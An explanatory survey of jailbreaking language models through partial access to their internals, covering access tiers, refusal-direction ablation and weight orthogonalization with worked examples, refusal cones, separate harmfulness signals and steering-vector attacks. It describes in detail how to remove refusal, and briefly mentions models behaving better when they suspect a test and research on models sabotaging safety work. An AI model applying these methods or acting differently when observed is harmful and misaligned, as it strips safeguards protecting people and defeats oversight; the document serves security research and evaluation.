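# Jailbreaking aligned language models with partial access to their internals: threat models and defences

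## What partial access means and who has it

A jailbreak is a technique that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. Most jailbreaks work through the prompt. For example, an attacker might present a harmful request as fiction or write it in a cipher, and the model answers where it would otherwise have refused. Someone who has downloaded all of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can instead retrain it to stop refusing. People with partial access fall between these two groups. They cannot copy the whole model, but they can see or change some of its internal values while it runs, or they hold one piece of it. Some companies sell this kind of access, researchers and auditors ask for it, and some ways of sharing hardware provide it as a by-product.

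### From tokens to text

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding layer replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, often several dozen. Each block uses attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, does further computation on each token separately, and adds the results to that token's vector. This running vector, which every block reads and updates, is called the residual stream. After the last block, an output head turns the last token's vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities by giving token j the value exp(z_j) divided by the sum of exp(z_k) over the whole vocabulary. The system picks one token from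 that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs again.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, write the whole chain in one line for a model cut into K stages:

p(next token | x) = M_out(M_K(… M_1(M_0(x)) …))

Here x is the input text, M_0 the embedding layer, M_1 to M_K successive groups of blocks, and M_out the output head. Each stage passes a grid of activations to the next, with one row per token. The model processes the entire prompt in the first pass. Each later pass processes only the newest token, and the attention layers reuse values they stored earlier. The activations computed from the prompt therefore influence every token of the answer, so changing them once, during the first pass, can affect the whole answer.

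The weights are the numbers inside the functions M. They are stored in a file and are the same for every request. Activations are what those functions produce from a particular text, and they are lost when the computation ends unless somebody records them. The two differ greatly in size. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, say that running a model with 530 billion weights takes a terabyte of memory. A vector added to the residual stream of a model with 8 billion weights may have about four thousand entries, which is small enough to email.

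### Refusal, and how researchers score its failure

A model trained only to predict text does not reliably refuse requests, so developers train it to do so afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example conversations that include refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training shifts the weights towards the kind they prefer. The resulting refusal behaviour is stored in the same weights as the model's other abilities. When the model runs, much of this behaviour depends on a single "refusal direction" in the activations, which an attacker with the right access can remove. An attacker with write access can set the activations directly instead of influencing them only through the text of a prompt.

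The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of replies to harmful requests that a judge, normally another language model, labels harmful. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label replies safe or unsafe on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories. It counted garbled or repetitive replies as safe, which is sensible because an attack that disturbs the model's internals can make its output incoherent. Human checks put the judge's precision at 94%, meaning that about 94 of every 100 replies it labelled harmful were harmful, but precision does not measure how many harmful replies the judge missed.

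*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) counts partly harmful replies as successes too, and reports a cruder rule-based score for comparison. The set-up matters at least as much as the judge. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) held the attacks fixed and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to give the model one of five ordinary personality types. One attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% against Llama-2-7B, while another's fell from 54% to 2% against Llama-3.1-8B. In 18 of 21 pairings of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than it had been with the default prompt. Harmful requests sent without a jailbreak failed every time, whichever personality the model had. Success rates from papers that use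 different judges and system prompts are therefore only loosely comparable.

### Levels of access, and a label with too many meanings

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the scale of access levels that most later work draws on. It describes auditors' access, but the levels apply equally well to attackers.

- **Black-box** access allows a user to choose inputs and see outputs.
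- **Grey-box** access adds some limited view of the inside, such as input embeddings, activations or the probabilities of tokens.
- **"De facto white-box"** access lets the user run any procedure on the model indirectly, including gradient computations and fine-tuning, but not copy the weights.
- **White-box** access is unrestricted: weights, activations, gradients and the ability to retrain.

A gradient, in this list, is a calculation of how a small change to each internal number would alter the output, which an attacker can use to choose what to change. Casper and colleagues also tabulate which techniques each level permits. In their table, the last two levels differ only in that someone with de facto white-box access cannot copy the parameters. Partial access is anything between black-box access and full possession of the weights, so it includes both middle levels and some positions the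 scale does not cover, such as owning one part of a model outright.

Papers disagree about what "grey-box" means. Park and colleagues use it for access to token-level log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities described above), and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the same example. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) instead classes log-probabilities as black-box access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) extends grey-box to reading activations and fine-tuning on one's own data, and reserves white-box for people who can also change activations. In digital forensics, *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) applies grey-box to a firm that deploys someone else's model and holds the logs, prompts and records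 of tool use, but has no access to the model's internals.

Write access to activations is labelled the least consistently. Korznikov and colleagues describe an attacker who injects vectors into a running model, and they call this black-box because the attacker never sees the weights or logits. *Activation Surgery* (2026) uses "white-box" for an attacker who overwrites activations but leaves the weights unchanged. *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* (2025) uses the same label, although its attacker also needs gradients and knowledge of the weights. Many papers avoid the problem by omitting intermediate levels of access. The survey *SoK* (2026) considers only black-box attackers and attackers with full access, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) covers only one prompt and one reply and expressly excludes privileged access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier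 AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on one set of access tiers. Until they do, the safest course is to check exactly what the attacker could read or change in any "grey-box" result.

### Who holds partial access

Three distinctions separate the cases better than the labels "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" do: whether the person can only read internal values or also write them, whether those values are activations or weights, and whether a change ends with the request or persists.

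| Who | Read or write | Activations or weights | One-off or lasting | What the operator still controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer of a steering service | Write; sees only the resulting text | Activations | One-off, repeatable with each request | The weights, the permitted vectors and their strength, filters on input and output |
| Outside evaluator | Often neither; read or write under deeper agreements | Activations; weights if the agreement includes fine-tuning | One-off, or lasting in a separate test copy | Whether to grant access, to which version, and for how long |
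| Researcher on a remotely hosted model | Read and write | Activations and gradients; sometimes temporary weight changes | One-off | The stored weights and the operations a request may contain |
| Worker in a distributed model | Read and write | Activations passing through its stage; that stage's weights | One-off in use, lasting if the network is training | The other stages, the two ends of the model, any checks on the worker |
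| Co-tenant on shared hardware | Mostly write, and nearly blind | Weights held in memory | Lasts until the operator reloads the model | The model, its interface, and who shares a machine with whom |
| Owner of a device with a partly protected model | Read and write outside the protected part | Both | Lasting | The part inside the protected hardware |
| Supplier of steering vectors | Write, through the person who installs the vector | Activations | Lasting, for as long as the vector stays in use | Everything, including the choice to install it |

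Activation steering, which the first and last rows involve, means adding a chosen vector to the residual stream during use to push the model towards a topic, tone or behaviour. The customer picks the vector and the operator's machines apply it. The supplier has no connection to the target model. According to *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), people can download ready-made vectors, and datasets for computing them, instead of doing the work in-house. A malicious supplier needs only one of those people to use its vector or dataset.

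The best-documented example of remote researcher access is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service built by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. A user writes an experiment as a small program with "getters", which copy values out of the running model, and "setters", which put altered values back in. NDIF runs the program on a model it has already loaded and returns the values the user asked to keep. The software can also express gradient calculations and weight updates, which puts it close to Casper's de facto white-box level. However, NDIF hosts open-weight models, so an attacker with enough hardware could download the same weights and run them without NDIF. The threat would be more serious if a developer offered such an interface to a closed model.

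Distributed inference splits a model too large for any one participant's machine among several. In the arrangement that Shi and colleagues study, the user's computer keeps the embedding layer and the output head, and each worker receives activations from the previous worker, runs its own blocks and passes the result on. Their malicious worker tries to silence the model rather than jailbreak it, but a jailbreaker in that position would have the same access. They assume that the worker knows the weights of every stage, since these networks mainly serve open-weight models, but doesn't control the stages that other people run. The worker also doesn't see the user's words, but this offers little protection, because *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) is about recovering a prompt from the activations that participants pass along.

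If the network is training a model, not just running one, a worker's changes remain in the model. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers an attacker who controls a single middle stage during fine-tuning and cannot directly see the input or output text. The attacker tries to plant a hidden trigger that makes the finished model answer unsafe prompts.

A co-tenant is another customer renting time on the same physical machine. They are granted no access, so they depend on a flaw in the isolation between customers, such as a memory fault that lets one program flip bits belonging to another. A device owner, by contrast, has physical possession of the model. A manufacturer may ship a model on a phone or in a car and place part of it in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose contents the owner cannot read or alter. The owner can inspect and change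 everything outside that area.

Monitoring code is another route to partial access, and it spans several of these rows. Engineers who host a model themselves often attach such code to log internal states or find out why the model is slow. *Activation Surgery* points out that an intruder who reaches such a system can use the same attachment points to overwrite activations. Ordinary customers of a closed model can't do this because, as *Latent Fusion Jailbreak* notes, standard commercial interfaces do not expose hidden states.

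### Why operators grant it

Some of the reasons for offering partial access are commercial. Goodfire's *Feature steering for reliable and expressive AI engineering* pitches steering to developers as "effectively zero data, no-code fine-tuning", for problems that prompting alone had not solved. Goodfire is describing its own product, but steering has a clear appeal because a customer can try a new vector as quickly as a new prompt. Distributed networks share activations because no participant could run the model alone. Academic services exist for a similar reason. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still studied models scoring under 40% on a standard knowledge test, long after much stronger open models had appeared.

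The most developed argument for inside access concerns safety testing. Finding a harmful reply proves that a model can produce one, but failing to find any proves little, because there are more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, as Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) remark in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Casper and colleagues add that text is discrete, so a tester cannot adjust a prompt gradually towards failure, whereas activations are continuous and gradients apply to them directly. Inside access also allows a different kind of evidence. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model flatters users by echoing their politics. Prompting can only produce examples in which the model did not do this, but an auditor who can read activations can train a probe, a small classifier that reads internal states, to guess the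 user's politics. If no probe can do it, the model probably does not carry the information it would need to flatter users this way.

Che and colleagues tested this argument on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, produced with eight methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge. They tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six attacks on activations or weights. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack. It also matched or beat a separate set of prompt attacks, which the UK AI Security Institute had kept private, on 60 of the 65. The success of activation attacks tended to correlate with that of prompt attacks, so testers could use it to roughly predict how well prompt attacks not yet invented would work.

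That is good evidence for inside access, with some qualifications. Nearly all of the 65 models are successive snapshots from eight training runs, so they are not close to 65 independent trials. The 64-of-65 result comes from changing weights, the deepest kind of access, so it is weaker evidence about access to activations. It also concerns buried knowledge, not refusal. When the team repeated the exercise on nine models trained to refuse, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but nine models were too few to show whether the success of the two kinds of attack is correlated. By contrast, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues for evaluating activation tampering and prompt attacks separately.

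Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates models for deception, makes a newer argument for giving evaluators deeper access, including white-box access. Some models can now tell a test from real use and may behave better when they suspect a test, which weakens any conclusion drawn from their replies. Apollo would benefit from such access, but the problem it describes is real, and better prompts alone may not fix it.

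Cen and Alur ask for less access. They treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should have, and they value it because the evidence directly concerns the system's behaviour, the same audit works on any design, and the company need not reveal trade secrets. They accept that some audits need more, such as log-probabilities, but consider full access to the training pipeline often unnecessary. The disagreement is partly about what an audit is for. An auditor checking a hiring tool for bias can learn a great deal from ordinary inputs, while one looking for the worst thing a model could do under attack has reason to want access to its internals.

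Access also has drawbacks for the developer. Charnock and colleagues observe that even log-probabilities can reveal a model's hidden dimensions, that activations and gradients make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model, and that supervising outsiders takes staff time. They think technical and contractual controls can probably contain these risks. They propose three tiers of access, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. They match these tiers to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term.

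In practice, outside testers get access near the bottom of that scale. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the deepest access any outside evaluator had to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was black-box, with the safety filters switched off. Switching off the filters is still a large concession, since it gives testers a more dangerous system even though they cannot see inside it. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested four models for a tendency to sabotage safety research, they could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. The European code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A developer can also refuse access altogether. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude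 Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let the AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

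## Removing the refusal direction from a model's activations

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed what someone with write access to a model's activations can change to suppress refusal, and much of the later work starts from their result. In each of 13 open chat models, they identified one direction in the residual stream that controlled refusal. Removing it sharply reduced refusal rates on harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. To find the direction, they needed only two sets of prompts and the ability to read activations. They did not retrain the models or collect examples of harmful answers.

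Researchers had already tried to steer refusal by adding vectors. According to Arditi and colleagues, one earlier method worked on multiple-choice questions but not on longer answers.

### Finding the direction and taking it out

A chat model receives the user's request inside a template, whose last few tokens mark the end of the request and the start of the answer. The team read the activations at these tokens, where the model has the whole request to draw on and has not yet begun to reply. At a given layer and token, they averaged the activations over a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless requests, and subtracted:

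r = mean(x over harmful prompts) − mean(x over harmless prompts)

This vector, r, is the difference in means, and its length is the distance between the two averages. Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂, which points the same way. Each combination of layer and token gives a candidate for r, and the team kept the one that worked best on a separate set of prompts.

As a toy example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the activations average (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

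Activation addition pushes the model towards refusal:

x′ = x + r

An activation of (5, 2) becomes (8, 6). Arditi and colleagues did this at one layer, for every token.

Directional ablation removes whatever amount of the direction is present:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The dot product r̂ · x measures how far x extends along r̂. For r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 2), it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. Subtracting 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.76, 3.68) from x leaves (2.24, −1.68), which has no component along r̂, since 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 1.68 = 0. Components perpendicular to r̂ don't change, so a 4,096-dimensional activation loses only one dimension. The team repeated the operation at every layer and token because a later block could otherwise add the component back.

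An attacker could also subtract r instead of ablating it, but this disturbs harmless requests much more. In the toy example, the average harmful activation has a component of 6.4 along r̂, and the average harmless one has 1.4. Subtracting r lowers both by 5. The harmful component becomes 1.4, the normal harmless level, but the harmless one becomes −3.6, a value the model would rarely produce by itself. Ablation sets both to zero, which is closer to the normal harmless value of 1.4. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) mentions a later refinement that accounts for the remaining offset.

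### What happened in the 13 models

The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. Some developers had trained their models to refuse by fine-tuning on examples and others had used preference training, so the finding does not depend on one training method. For each model, the team computed r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then tested ablation on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench.

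They gave each reply a refusal score, by checking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and a safety score, using Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content. The two scores don't always match. When asked for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, one edited model agreed to help but then explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Another began with a refusal phrase but then gave a harmful answer.

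Unmodified models refused nearly all the harmful requests, and ablation cut refusals and produced unsafe answers across the set. Arditi and colleagues give exact figures for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, alongside two other ways of disabling refusal:

| Change to the model | Replies with a refusal phrase | Replies judged safe | Prediction loss on harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% | 0.195 |
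| Directional ablation | 1% | 15% | 0.213 |
| Subtracting r at one layer | 1% | 16% | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful answers | 0% | 8% | 0.273 |

The last column measures how badly each version predicts the unmodified model's answers to harmless prompts, so lower is better. Ablation barely changed this loss, while subtraction more than doubled it, as the toy example suggests. Fine-tuning removed slightly more of the safe replies but required a dataset of harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

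Adding r instead of removing it induced refusals in tests on 100 harmless instructions that the models would normally follow, sometimes with invented reasons. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that the poses "can put strain on the body".

Ablation did little damage to general ability. The edited models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic fell by less than one percentage point on average. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Qwen 7B was an exception, falling from 48.1% to 41.8% on arithmetic word problems. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was the only benchmark on which all 13 models did worse, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. One of its questions is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The normal Llama-3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited version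 offered possible motives for the cover-up. Ablation seems to make a model less willing to contradict the user, as well as less likely to refuse.

The edited Llama-3 8B still repeated a refusal sentence when asked to, so the edit does not work by blocking particular words. It does not erase the underlying knowledge either. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, removed the direction from newer models answering multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the letters the models chose hardly changed.

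Safety training seems to strengthen an existing refusal mechanism more than it creates a new one. Arditi and colleagues compared four models with their base versions, which had learned only to predict text. The base versions' activations already lined up with the refusal direction on harmful prompts and not on harmless ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, cite evidence that base models already refuse some harmful requests, though the mechanism is much weaker in them.

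Prompts can also change the component along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues appended a nonsensical adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests for Qwen 1.8B. The component fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. Attention heads that normally attend to the harmful request had shifted to the suffix. This was one suffix on one small model, but the multiple-choice study found a similar effect. Epifantsev and colleagues took questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused in open-ended form and measured cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) with the refusal direction. It was about 0.11 to 0.12 for the open-ended questions and under 0.04 for the same questions with answer options, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts.

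### The same edit made in the weights

Directional ablation changes activations while the model runs, but anyone holding the weights can get the same result by editing them once. Each block computes some internal vector t, multiplies it by an output matrix W, and adds the product to the residual stream. Write P for the operation "remove the component along r̂", which as a matrix is I − r̂r̂ᵀ. Ablating the stream after the block has written to it gives

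P(x + Wt) = Px + PWt

If the attacker has ablated the stream at every earlier step, x already has no component along r̂, so Px = x. The result is

x + (PW)t

This is what the block would have produced with PW in place of W. The matrix PW does not depend on the prompt, so the attacker can compute it in advance and store it. If the attacker does this for every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding matrix, and for any output biases, the component never appears. Arditi and colleagues call the edit weight orthogonalization, while hobbyists who use it to make "uncensored" versions of open models call it abliteration.

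In the toy example, ablating the activations and editing the weights give the same result. If the ablated activation is (2.24, −1.68) and the next block writes (1, 1), the sum is (3.24, −0.68), which has a component of 1.4 along r̂. Ablating that component leaves (2.40, −1.80). With edited weights, the block writes (0.16, −0.12), which is (1, 1) with its component along r̂ removed. Adding this to (2.24, −1.68) also gives (2.40, −1.80).

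For this attack, write access to activations at every layer is as useful as access to the weights. If a company let customers erase any direction throughout the network, they could remove the model's refusals even if the weights stayed secret. The company would still control each request and reply, whereas an edited copy of leaked weights works for anyone who downloads it.

Access to a single layer may be nearly enough to suppress refusal. Subtracting r at one layer of Llama-3 8B suppressed refusal about as well as full ablation, and changing one bias vector in the weights has exactly the same effect as this subtraction. An operator who exposes only one layer therefore limits the quality of the attacker's output more than the chance that the model complies.

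The attacker also needs r. Computing it as a difference in means requires read access to activations, but not to gradients or weights. An attacker who can modify activations but not read them has to get r elsewhere, for example by computing it on an open copy of the same model.

The proof of equivalence also assumes that each matrix's output goes straight into the residual stream, but some model designs first rescale that output by a separate factor for each coordinate. If the second factor in the toy example were 2, the edited write (0.16, −0.12) would become (0.16, −0.24), which has a component along r̂ again. The simple weight edit is then incomplete, but ablating the stream itself still works, and someone with all the weights can do that while running the model.

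### One direction or a whole cone

Removing one direction was enough to disable refusal in these models, but other directions might have worked too. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, using gradients instead of averaging activations. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones.

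They found many, arranged in what they call concept cones. An N-dimensional cone starts from N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N and contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive.

The coefficients cannot be negative because adding a negative multiple of a refusal direction would make refusal less likely. When N = 1, the cone is a single ray, which corresponds to the single direction in Arditi's title. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as N grew, and larger models supported more dimensions.

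Directions can be perpendicular without being independent, so ablating one of the five may not leave the other four working. When the team ablated one direction, the other also weakened in later layers, because the blocks in between mix them. They therefore devised a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer.

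Several directions passed, and ablating any one of them let through a clearly larger number of harmful requests than ablating a random direction did. But they were weaker than the original direction. In Gemma 2 2B, the team had to remove at least four independent directions together to outperform removing the difference-in-means direction alone. That suggests one strong mechanism and several weaker ones, at least in that model.

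The lesser directions do not seem to be artefacts of the search. Wollschläger and colleagues built prompt suffixes that suppressed one of them, and prompts with these suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction itself. The method is somewhat circular, though, because the harmful answers that guided the search came from models whose original refusal direction the team had ablated. The search therefore partly favoured other ways to reproduce the same effect. The team acknowledges that using the same target answers throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

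The gradient method also reduced the damage to TruthfulQA scores by 40% on average, so part of that damage had come from a rougher estimate of the direction. An attacker who wants this improvement needs gradients, which require deeper access than reading activations.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models refuse for reasons other than danger, such as a missing capability or a question too vague to answer. Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and harmless requests that sound dangerous. They used three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion weights.

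The refusal directions clearly differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 and several pairs close to perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to each other than to those for refusals based on missing information or ability. Yet adding almost any of the directions had the same effect on how often the model refused. In Gemma 2, adding any one of the 11 raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on requests the model should refuse and to 93–100% on harmless ones.

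The team also tried weaker settings and reports the same trade-off there, with the non-safety directions taking effect slightly more gradually. This check matters because figures that close to 100% leave little room for differences and could make very different directions look alike. The models' wording did vary with the direction. A direction from incomplete questions made models say tersely that they were confused, and one from requests that treat the model as a person made them stress that they were not human.

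*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar split. Adding either a "don't know" direction or a safety direction generally increased refusals, but the choice of direction affected the reason the model gave. The size of the increase depended heavily on the model family, and was largest in Llama models and smallest in Gemma models.

Joad and colleagues explain the pattern with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation into a small number of active features, many of which match concepts people can name. They found a core set of features across the refusal categories and a long tail of features specific to particular topics or styles. Directions that differ overall can therefore share the part that triggers refusal.

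The paper's ablation results are harder to interpret. The text says that removing the safety direction nearly eliminates safety refusals but leaves refusal rates of about 30% to 50% in several other categories. But on a common pool of refused prompts, removing the main safety direction reversed only 12.5% of refusals in Qwen, 14.1% in Llama 3 and 1.8% in Gemma 2. Those figures don't fit the description well, and they don't fit Arditi's result on the same Llama-3 8B model either. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma 2. So removing one direction could still reverse most refusals, but that direction had to be computed from a sufficiently varied set of examples.

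### Harmfulness is separate from refusal

Arditi and colleagues used the name "refusal direction" cautiously because they had found the direction by comparing harmful prompts, which models refuse, with harmless prompts, which models answer. The difference could therefore represent refusal, harm, danger or some mixture. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

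Zhao and colleagues read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, including the chat template. At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model would refuse, so harmful requests that it answered sat with the other requests it answered. Each position yielded its own direction, and for Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1.

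Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so refusal alone could not show that they represent different things. Researchers therefore asked the model whether a harmless request, such as making a cake, could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. In this test, "No" sounds like a refusal but means that the request is safe. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is strong evidence that the directions have separate roles, because a single signal for "harmful, so refuse" should have changed the answer in both cases.

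*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. This fits Joad's finding that the safety categories cluster together, since Joad's most distant directions came from refusals unrelated to harm.

Some jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high, and fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. An operator may therefore be able to use the harmfulness signal to detect a harmful request even when the model no longer refuses it, unless the attacker has altered that signal too.

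Translation can produce the same gap by accident. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful prompts into 18 languages and tried them on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of them in English and other widely used languages, but more than 70% in languages with less training data. For Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, simple classifiers could still tell harmful from harmless requests by their activations, but the signal often did not trigger refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the harmfulness signal faded in the later layers. The study counts any reply that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, so the 70% probably includes some useless answers.

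### Where a single direction is not enough

Arditi's finding that a single direction can control refusal has held up fairly well, with some exceptions. Other teams have removed refusals using one direction in newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. But "a single direction" is too simple a description of how models represent refusal, given the cones, the category-specific features and the separate harmfulness signal.

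Whether removing the refusal direction works depends partly on how the researcher computes it. Wollschläger and colleagues found that for many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most of the candidate directions computed by averaging caused too many side effects to be useful. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an experiment by Petrov in which harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones yielded no working refusal direction. If that result generalises, the direction found by the usual method partly reflects a difference in subject matter between the two sets of prompts.

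*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no usable single direction in the models it examined. It studies attacks that write the opening of the model's answer in advance, so it looked for refusal in the first few tokens of the reply rather than at the end of the prompt. The best direction separated refusals from compliance with a score of 0.727, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding a refusal direction also failed to restore refusals under the attack. This is good evidence that refusal is more spread out once an answer has begun, but weaker evidence against Arditi's result, which concerns an intervention before and throughout the reply.

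*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the refusal direction in increasing amounts and compared refusals in conversation with refusals to carry out a harmful action through a software tool. In every model where both kinds of refusal eventually broke down, the tool refusals broke down first. Conversational refusals often lasted until stronger ablation would have made the model unusable. Testing only in conversation could therefore overestimate the safety of an agent (a model that acts through tools).

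*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 with their predecessors and finds that the newer models are not uniformly harder to attack in this way. Developers can, however, train models specifically to keep refusing under ablation. All of these experiments used open models. Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not carry over to larger proprietary systems, and outsiders cannot check this without access to those systems' activations.

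## Steering services that change activations without exposing weights

A customer of a steering service sees only the model's text, so they may be unable to compute a refusal direction. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov and colleagues found that adding vectors can jailbreak a model without one. Even random vectors made models answer some harmful requests, although any single vector failed on most requests.

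### What the customer controls

Steering here is activation addition at one layer, with an adjustable strength:

x′ = x + αv

Here v has length 1 and sets the direction of the added vector, while α, the steering strength, sets its length. Activations are much longer in some models and layers than in others, so the same α could be a small change in one and an overwhelming change in another. Korznikov and colleagues therefore set α = c × μ, where μ is the average length of an activation at that layer and c is a relative strength. If activations average a length of 10, then c = 0.1 adds a vector of length 1. They added the vector at every token of the prompt and reply except the special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation.

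Some of their vectors were random directions, which have no meaning and served as a control. Any harm they cause must come from disturbing the model, not from the concept a vector stands for. The others were features from a sparse autoencoder, which works in two steps:

z = TopK(W_eᵀx), x̂ = W_d z

The encoder W_e scores every feature for the activation x, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder W_d has one column per feature. The sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's score, is x̂, an approximation of x. Each column is a direction in activation space, so a service can offer a feature as a control by letting customers add its column to the residual stream. A short label describes the kind of text that activates the feature.

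For the main experiment, the team drew 1,000 random vectors for each of three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B) and took 1,000 features from an autoencoder that Goodfire had trained on Llama 3.1 8B. They tried every vector on all 100 JailbreakBench requests, for 100,000 replies per set of vectors. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. The team kept the steering strength moderate, at a level that lowered Llama's score on the MMLU knowledge test by less than 1%.

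### Harm from random vectors and innocent features

Random steering produced harmful answers in 4.6% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering with features also produced harmful answers in 4.6% of cases on Llama.

These averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of request. On Llama, 13% of attempts succeeded for fraud and deception, against 0.1% for sexual content and for economic harm. A customer can also try again with a different vector. If attempts were independent, an even chance of at least one success would take about five attempts at 13% and about 700 at 0.1%. To check the judge, the team took one reply labelled harmful for each of the 100 requests, which implies that every request produced such a reply with at least one random vector.

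Features and random vectors succeeded equally often overall, but the features were applied at a later layer, where steering generally has less effect. In a smaller test that used the same layer and strength for both, features succeeded 1 to 4 percentage points more often. A meaningful direction is probably slightly more dangerous than a random one, though this conclusion is based on a single harmful request.

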